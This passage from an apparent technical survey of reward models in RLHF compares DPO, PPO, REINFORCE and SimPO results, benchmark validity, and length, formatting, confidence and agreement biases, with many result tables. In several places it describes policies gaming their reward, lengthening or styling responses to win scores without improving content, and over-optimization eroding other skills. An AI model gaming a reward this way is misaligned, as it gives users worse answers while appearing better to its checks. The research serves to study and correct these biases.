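| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 1,472 |

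No policy beat the starting model on all four benchmarks. Every policy improved on MT-Bench, but the team used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep, so these gains are probably a little inflated. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 2.4 points either way on Arena-Hard. The second round of DPO added little to the first, so most of DPO's gain came from the human ratings. None of the policies' responses became much longer, even though the weighted score had no penalty for verbosity.

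PPO's 4-point drop on TruthfulQA is one of the larger changes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy got worse at answering multiple-choice questions because the training prompts contained few of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first DPO model used prompts from the same dataset and gained 3 points. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness with four of five datasets, by 2.5 points on average across all five, although PPO did better overall.

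PPO and related methods did much better in the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, where Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with their best single-score reward model. They also tried REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO that has no critic and compares each response's reward with the average reward of three other responses to the same prompt.

| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
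|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Best DPO variant | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

DPO trained on a fixed set of human preferences, while the other two methods kept generating new responses and scoring them, so the comparison doesn't show how DPO would do with fresh pairs labelled by the same reward model. REINFORCE made responses 27% longer. Its AlpacaEval score is adjusted for length, which suggests much of the improvement is real, but its Arena-Hard score is not.

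### ArmoRM as a labeller for SimPO

The best-known use of ArmoRM to label training pairs comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. SimPO is a relative of DPO that does without the reference model. It treats a response's average log-probability per token as its reward, and asks for the chosen response to lead by at least a margin γ:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

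Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so without dividing by length, training has to raise the probability of a long chosen response much further before it exceeds that of a short rejected one. In one setting, removing the division cut the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9% and increased the average length from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. A training method can therefore add length bias even if the labels are fair.

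Meng and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They first ranked the responses with PairRM, an older model, and later repeated the work with ArmoRM. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for SimPO, DPO and two other preference-training methods.

| Training method | Win rate, PairRM labels | Win rate, ArmoRM labels | Length, PairRM labels | Length, ArmoRM labels |
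|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 1,909 | 1,878 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 1,983 | 1,830 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 1,883 | 2,000 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 1,825 | 1,777 |

The starting model had a win rate of 26.0% and an average length of 1,920. ArmoRM's labels improved all nine methods the team tested, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. Part of SimPO's gain may come from new values of β and γ, which the team changed at the same time. Responses got longer with DPO but shorter with SimPO, so the same reward model can affect length differently depending on the training method.

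These results may overstate how good ArmoRM is, because GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2 and much of ArmoRM's training data consists of GPT-4's ratings. A policy that learned GPT-4's preferences from ArmoRM would win more comparisons without being more useful. Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, offers a partial check. The team also trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on ArmoRM's labels, and it ranked 25th there, up from 36th for the original. Voters can also be swayed by style, but they didn't supply the ratings used to train ArmoRM.

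Users reported that the released Llama model had become worse at other tasks. In response, Meng and colleagues trained it at several learning rates and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
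| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Chat performance rose to a win rate of 44.6% with almost no loss elsewhere, but over the last 9 points of improvement, the mathematics score fell by nearly 20 points. This looks like over-optimization, because the score closest to the training signal keeps rising while other abilities decline. But the reward model is unlikely to be the only cause. Gemma, trained with the same method and labeller, improved from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and kept its mathematics score (87.4 before, 88.0 after). Meng and colleagues describe the Llama result as catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites old skills.

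### Pairs for a chosen mixture of goals

A developer can score a set of responses once on separate attributes, then build different training sets from them, such as one that favours honesty and another that favours brevity, without new responses or human ratings. But the preference labels only change where the attributes rank the responses differently. Judging by the HelpSteer2 ratings, moving from equal weights on helpfulness and correctness to a 90/10 split would change only about 4% of the labels.

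A policy trained on one mixture may do badly if users care about something else. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, tested ways to prevent this. They built on REBEL, an algorithm that uses the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. REBEL takes two responses to a prompt, A and B, and minimises

$$\left(\frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{\eta} - (r_A - r_B)\right)^2$$

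where Δ is how much the update changes a response's log-probability, $r$ is the response's reward, and η sets the size of the step. If A has a much higher reward than B, its probability should rise much more than B's.

The robust versions minimise the loss on the worst set of examples within some distance of the training data. One of them does this by weighting each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its current loss and $\tau$ is a constant. The policy then learns most from the pairs it fits worst, which should make it depend less on what is typical of the training mixture.

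In a small experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 with a reward that mixed two emotion scores, with a weight of 0.1 on anger and 0.9 on fear. After training, they varied the weight on anger from 0 to 1. DPO and ordinary REBEL did well near 0.1 and steadily worse further away, while the robust versions of REBEL declined less.

For a more realistic test, Sahu and Wells had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and labelled the pairs with a mixture of two ArmoRM objectives. On 128 new prompts, they then measured two objectives that had been part of training (helpfulness and correctness) and three that were unseen (honesty, coherence and a score labelled "ArmoRM"). DPO and ordinary REBEL did noticeably worse on the unseen objectives, and the robust versions of REBEL did best.

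This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds, because ArmoRM supplied both the training labels and the test scores. A policy that exploited a flaw in ArmoRM's backbone could improve on every objective at once. The unseen objectives also aren't independent of the training objectives. Human ratings of coherence and helpfulness overlap, and if "ArmoRM" means the combined score, it already includes the two training objectives. The paper also describes the mixture inconsistently, as equally weighted and as having a weight of 0.1 on one objective, although this may make little difference for helpfulness and correctness.

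### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results, which suggests that the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n. The results cover seven tasks, including mathematics, code and factual questions, and the benchmark's factuality questions were the best predictor. However, the team deliberately used a weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that choosing among them made little difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for the stronger policies that developers most want to improve.

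The benchmark was a much poorer guide to PPO results. These are seven of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested. They used each one to train the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 before training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of tasks, so their figures aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
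|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking responses, yet it barely improved the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark. The benchmark still identifies reward models bad enough to do harm. The reward model trained on reversed labels did far worse than random guessing on the benchmark and lowered the policy's score by 16 points.

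Best-of-n needs only a correct order among responses that the policy already writes. PPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and it moves the policy towards responses it rarely wrote before. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on the model's accuracy. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but scores them all nearly the same gives PPO little to learn from. A mismatch between the reward model's starting model and the policy also hurts PPO, and loosening the KL penalty didn't fix this.

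Ivison and colleagues had already found a similar pattern with the original RewardBench. They built reward models in two sizes, training each size on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of datasets, and used each of the four models to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 56.8 before this training.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n | Mathematics after PPO | All tasks after PPO |
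|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy, but only by 0.2 points, and all four policies were within 1.2 points of one another. A lead of almost 19 points on RewardBench therefore seems to have brought no benefit, but these differences are too small to conclude that it did harm. The differences were larger for best-of-n, where both 70B models beat both 13B models despite scoring lower on RewardBench than the higher-scoring 13B model.

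*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the results of RLHF among top reward models. One possible reason is that developers had started to tune their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect this too, because scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. For PPO, they advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than use the released reward model as it is.

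## Length bias

Reward models often give longer responses higher scores. This is a bias only if length raises the score while quality stays the same. This bias is hard to measure because longer responses are sometimes better.

### Where the bias comes from

In preference data, chosen responses tend to be longer than rejected ones. Length is therefore an easy way to predict which response people chose, and a reward model can learn to use it without judging the content.

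Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the extent of length bias in an early study, *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD contains pairs of responses that a language model wrote under instructions designed to make one of them worse. They then sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight.

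| Dataset | Pairs where the longer response was chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Within-prompt correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The slight tendency in WebGPT could lead to a correlation of 0.72 because the correlation also depends on how much else the reward model has learned. A Bradley-Terry model that learned only which response is longer would fit the data best by scoring the longer one log(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23 points higher. That gap is small, but length would decide every ranking because nothing else would separate the responses. With an accuracy of 61.5%, the WebGPT model had not learned much besides length.

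Singhal and colleagues also tracked how much higher the reward model scored the chosen response than the rejected one in each training pair. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model never learned to predict the choice in them. When the model scored one response much higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not people had chosen it. The model seems to have learned to favor length from a fairly small set of easy pairs and then applied that preference everywhere.

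To test whether the imbalance in the data explains the bias, the team removed pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, at every size of length difference. The correlation fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack. With length no longer useful, accuracy also fell, to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing, and 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62, possibly because other features of the better responses are also more common in long text.

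Length bias had a large effect on policies trained with PPO. Researchers sorted responses into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards before and after training within each range. Gains within these ranges made up only 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest of the increase came from writing longer responses.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that reads only the length:

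$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest at a target length $L$, which was between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. The table shows how often language models judged each method's responses to be better than the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
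| PPO with the length formula and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward models did no better overall than the formula. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses was longer on average than what the formula-trained policy wrote, yet won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, training for length also improved the content.

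### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A *pooled* correlation compares length and reward across all responses to all prompts. A *within-prompt* correlation compares only responses to the same prompt, and researchers then average the results over prompts. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Length (words) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what a prime number is | 100 | 1.2 |
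| | 150 | 1.0 |
| | 200 | 0.8 |
| Plan a week in Peru | 400 | 3.2 |
| | 450 | 3.0 |
| | 500 | 2.8 |

The pooled correlation between length and reward is +0.91 because the travel plans are longer and have higher rewards than the responses to the other prompt. Within each prompt, the correlation is −1, so best-of-n would pick the shortest response.

The pooled correlation is partly arbitrary for a Bradley-Terry model, because training doesn't fix the level of the scores for each prompt. Subtracting 2 from the rewards of all three travel plans would change the pooled correlation from +0.91 to −0.26 without changing any of the model's predictions.

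The difference is also large in practice. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts with five reward models. The correlation between length and reward averaged 0.316 in absolute value when pooled across prompts, and 0.10 within prompts. They also tested a correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which lowered the pooled figure to 0.037 but not the within-prompt figure, which was 0.116. Best-of-n and preference pairs depend on comparisons within a prompt, where the correction did not help on average, so a developer who checked only the pooled figure would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

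*PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward for 5,000 prompts with five responses each. Chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than rejected ones, and the longest response won for 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right, but the longest response still won more often than the 20% expected by chance. If length and reward are jointly normal among responses to a prompt, a share of 30.8% implies a within-prompt correlation of a little under 0.3, about the value used in the earlier best-of-n calculations.

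Both kinds of correlation can miss a curved relationship. If reward rises with length up to 300 words and then falls equally steeply, the correlation can be zero even though length has a strong effect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming a straight line, and fits a curve instead.

### Pairs that differ only in length

A correlation between length and reward can't show whether length causes the higher reward, since longer responses may also be more accurate or complete. Controlled pairs address this by changing the length while keeping the content as similar as possible. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* also uses pairs with different content but similar length, which a reward model can rank correctly only by using something other than length.

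Reber and colleagues applied their double-rewriting method to several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also tested a reward model built to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including its length bias. The improvement was smaller than it first appeared because FsfairX's original bias had been overestimated.

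Some effect remains in other tests that use the same method. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made verbose and plain versions of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges preferred the verbose version 60.1% of the time. The team also studied four other features, such as jargon and vagueness, and had people judge the same pairs. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

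It's difficult to change a response's length without also changing its content. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the plain answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version also names suitable exercises and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. A reward model that scores it higher might be responding to the additional information.

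### Newer reward models can penalise length

Fein and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using GSM8K, where each question has a definite answer. They generated 100 solutions to each question with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took one correct and one incorrect solution. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

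If length has no effect, a reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The tested models were an older DeBERTa-based model, three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, and a Llama model from the developers of RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
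| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% score on the verbose versions reflects a preference for long text. On a benchmark where correct answers happened to be longer, that preference would look like an ability to identify correct answers.

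The four newer models have the opposite problem. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the incorrect solution higher in 19% of the concise comparisons and 44% of the verbose ones, so for many questions it would choose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated by developers to remove the preference for length. They cite *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, in which Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) also observed that corrections for length bias often go too far.

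The evidence for overcorrection is good, but the cause is less certain. DeBERTa differs from the newer models in architecture, size and training data, and the experiment doesn't compare the same model trained with and without curation. The rewriting may also have made the verbose solutions worse. An 8-billion-parameter model prompted to triple the length of a simple calculation may add confusing or mistaken steps, which a reward model should penalize.

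The same five models look different when measured by correlation. Fein and colleagues used Spearman's correlation for the RewardBench 2 figures and Pearson's for the others, so the columns aren't exactly comparable.

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
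| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

Every model has a clearly positive pooled correlation between response length and reward on RewardBench 2, including the four that penalised verbose solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest penalty in the controlled test, although this column alone would suggest that it favours long responses.

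On GSM8K, the newer models' within-prompt correlations are close to zero. This may be consistent with the controlled test, because the correlations come from 64 ordinary attempts at each question, and few of these are likely to differ in length as much as a 171-word solution and its 477-word rewrite. The penalty may apply mainly to heavy padding. If so, it would have little effect on best-of-n with an ordinary policy, but would matter more for a policy that had already learned to write very long responses.

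The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Skywork-Llama-8B gives slightly higher rewards to longer responses on AlpacaEval's general requests, but lower rewards to padded answers to mathematics problems. A model that penalises padding can still be influenced by presentation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the smallest of the three Skywork models is right 90.3% of the time on RM-Bench when style favours the correct answer, but only 54.8% when it favours the wrong one. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the figures are 97.0% and 86.5%.

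### Whether preferring longer answers is a mistake

People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a response into two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. On this view, length affects a judge's choice mainly because longer answers contain more information.

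Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers in various styles and compare each with its ordinary answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But repeating the same answer three times or padding it with broad, unrelated detail lowered the win rate below 50%, so length alone did not determine GPT-4's choices. Asking GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

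These experiments measure GPT-4's preferences, which could be mistaken. In one example, where the task was to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the long answer, while people chose the short one. The results also may not apply to reward models, which give a score without first reasoning about the answer and may be more likely to score padded answers too highly.

Whether length counts as a bias depends partly on which other features are measured. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if it doesn't help predict true quality once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Length is probably spurious if those features include the amount of useful information. But if they include only tone and layout, length may be the best available sign of how informative a response is, so it would count as relevant. Researchers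 who measure different features could therefore disagree about whether a reward model has a length bias, even if they agree about the quality of every response.

Fein and colleagues reply that a reward model doesn't need to be neutral about length in general, but length shouldn't change the reward when correctness is the same, and in particular shouldn't make a wrong answer beat a right one. The second requirement is hard to dispute, since neither useful detail nor brevity makes a wrong answer to a sum better than a right one. By this standard, DeBERTa's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' penalty for them are both faults.

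The first part is more debatable. A student may learn more from a 477-word solution than from a 171-word one, while someone checking homework may want only the short version, so correctness alone can't determine which should score higher. Bu and colleagues say the error is assuming that longer responses are *universally* preferred, which still allows for preferring them on some prompts. Requests for advice or creative writing may have no definite answer to hold fixed, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in those cases.

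### What a verbosity head can and cannot do

A separate verbosity head predicts how verbose a response is, and Wang and colleagues expected it to help the model distinguish verbosity from overall quality. But it doesn't correct errors in the other ratings. If annotators overrate long responses, adding 0.2 points of helpfulness for each extra point of verbosity, the helpfulness head that best predicts their ratings will reproduce this error, however well another head predicts verbosity. With a frozen backbone like ArmoRM's, the verbosity ratings can't affect the helpfulness head. If the backbone is also trained, training on the verbosity ratings tends to make it represent verbosity more clearly. This could make it easier for the helpfulness head to ignore verbosity or to rely on it, since the loss function doesn't penalise either.

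Careful ratings may do more to prevent length bias than the extra verbosity head. The correlation between helpfulness ratings and response length in characters was 0.195 in the original HelpSteer and only 0.085 in HelpSteer2, so a helpfulness head has less of a length preference to learn from the newer data. But these correlations are pooled across prompts. If difficult prompts tend to get long but unhelpful responses, annotators could still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Researchers could test Wang and colleagues' argument directly by training the same reward model with and without the verbosity ratings, then comparing the helpfulness scores on pairs that differ only in length.

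## Biases towards formatting, confidence, agreement and familiar writing

Besides length, a reward model may favour bold text, a confident tone, agreement with the user, or writing typical of a particular language model, even when these features don't make the response better. Most of the evidence comes from controlled pairs of responses like those used to study length.

### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of formatting bias. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by removing the feature from responses that had it, then had several models compare the two versions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, with ties counted as half a win.

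| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| List | 75.8 | 68.5 | 50.5 |
| Emoji | 86.8 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5 | 28.5 | 34.5 |
| Link | 87.3 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8 | 59.5 | 28.5 |

With 200 pairs, a result between about 43% and 57% is consistent with no bias. By this standard, ArmoRM is neutral on lists and emoji, but it almost always prefers bold text. ArmoRM's frozen backbone is from FsfairX, so their results differ because of ArmoRM's attribute heads and how it combines them. On average, ArmoRM's results are 19 points from 50%, compared with 24 for FsfairX and 35 for GPT-4 Turbo.

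Zhang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's attributes for reducing formatting bias, since they have less to do with formatting than an overall preference does. But FsfairX's mild bias towards links and an affirmative tone became a bias against both in ArmoRM. The verbosity penalty may be responsible, because links and affirmative opening phrases make a response longer, whereas bold adds no words.

A small amount of biased preference data is enough to produce these effects. The team trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs from which they had removed every response with a list, and it preferred lists in 51.0% of the test pairs. They then added pairs in which the chosen response differed from the rejected one only by having a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or at most about 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. For bold text, adding 0.70% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88.0%.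 A likely reason is that the responses in each added pair differed only in the feature, and no other training pairs contained it. The same number of pairs would probably have less effect in ordinary data, where rejected responses contain lists too.

Rating attributes separately may reduce formatting bias in the data. In most of the datasets the team examined, chosen responses had more bold text and lists than rejected ones, whether people or GPT-4 made the choice. The imbalance was smaller in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated four qualities separately. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, which might explain the difference.

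People also tend to prefer lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response in a pair of training examples had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. In controlled pairs, the models they tested preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. But the reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The preference for lists may therefore be mostly an exaggerated human taste, while the preference for jargon looks more like a mistake.

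### When style and correctness conflict

A win rate doesn't show how strong a bias is. ArmoRM could prefer bold text in 98% of pairs by a margin too small to affect any other comparison. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh a factual mistake. It has a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, bold text and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" if the correct response has the more elaborate style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

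In one example, URM, a multi-attribute reward model, gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

| Reward model | What it outputs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
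|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | One score | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | One score | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| URM (Llama 3.1 8B) | Attribute scores, then one score | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Attribute scores | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |

A hard accuracy below 50% means that style outweighs correctness in most hard comparisons. The Skywork model got only 28.4% of the hard comparisons right in mathematics and 30.7% in code. These were also the two subjects where it was least accurate overall, and a reward model that can't find the error has little except style to judge by.

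The two multi-attribute models have smaller gaps between easy and hard accuracy, which means style affects them less. Their normal accuracy is no better, so they aren't better at recognising mistakes. Liu and colleagues also examined the separate correctness and verbosity scores from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's largest multi-attribute model. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only for safety prompts, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. This is one of the few direct tests of a named head, and it suggests that the "correctness" score may be a poor measure of correctness when the error is subtle.

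Newer results show that size alone doesn't solve the problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that INF-ORM, a single-score model with 70 billion parameters, is 92.8% accurate on easy comparisons and 52.4% accurate on hard ones. The much smaller Skywork-Llama-8B reaches 86.5% on the hard ones. *BiasReducer* reports accuracies of 45% to 60% on hard comparisons for five other single-score models before any correction.

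Scores from different papers are hard to compare, possibly because the papers average over subjects differently. InternLM2-7B's hard accuracy is 45.1% in the original paper and 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. FsfairX's is 43.3% in the original paper and 49.8% in the paper by Shinoda and colleagues. ArmoRM's is 55.8% in another paper, which is higher than either figure for its backbone, FsfairX, but different averaging could account for some of that gap.

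*BiasReducer* also includes a test built from Chatbot Arena votes, using pairs in which people chose the less stylish response. The five models agreed with people on only 33% of these pairs on average, and these errors can't be attributed to human taste for style.

### How often a bias overturns a correct judgement

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve biases. Most of its tests start with a pair of responses that people have already ranked. A language model then removes a feature, such as an attractive layout, from the better response and adds it to the worse one. A second language model checks that the better response is still better. The main measure is the percentage of the tested model's correct judgements that become incorrect after the edit.

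Nine of the biases apply to reward models that score one response at a time. All seven such models in the study output a single score.

| Reward model | Formatting | Confident tone | Agreement or flattery | All nine biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 22.2 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 46.8 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
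| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B base) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |
| AllenAI (Tulu 3 8B) | 40.4 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 50.2 | 28.1 | 16.6 | 23.0 |

In every model, formatting overturns more correct judgements than a confident tone or agreement does. Accuracy on the original pairs doesn't predict this weakness. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model and AllenAI's Instruct model both judged about 83% of those pairs correctly, but the edits overturned 11.4% of the Skywork model's correct judgements and 23.3% of the AllenAI model's.

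These percentages overstate the bias of the best models, because rewriting can also change a judgement by accident. For the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, 288 judgements went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The model's 20.4% for formatting probably still reflects a real bias, since it is much higher than the 3.6% for adding citations and other appeals to authority.

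The tests for gender and race bias are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues add a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better response, which overturns 15% to 55% of correct judgements. A reward model could reasonably give a response a lower score because the assistant makes an irrelevant claim about itself. Testing a neutral statement, such as one about the speaker's height, would help to separate this effect from gender or race bias.

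### Confidence

Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models, which each output a single score, on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared plain answers with ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a reward model that is accurate on the subject should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

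The table includes the results of this test and of the tests of agreement with the user described below.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Picks the user's wrong answer (%) | Picks the user's right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
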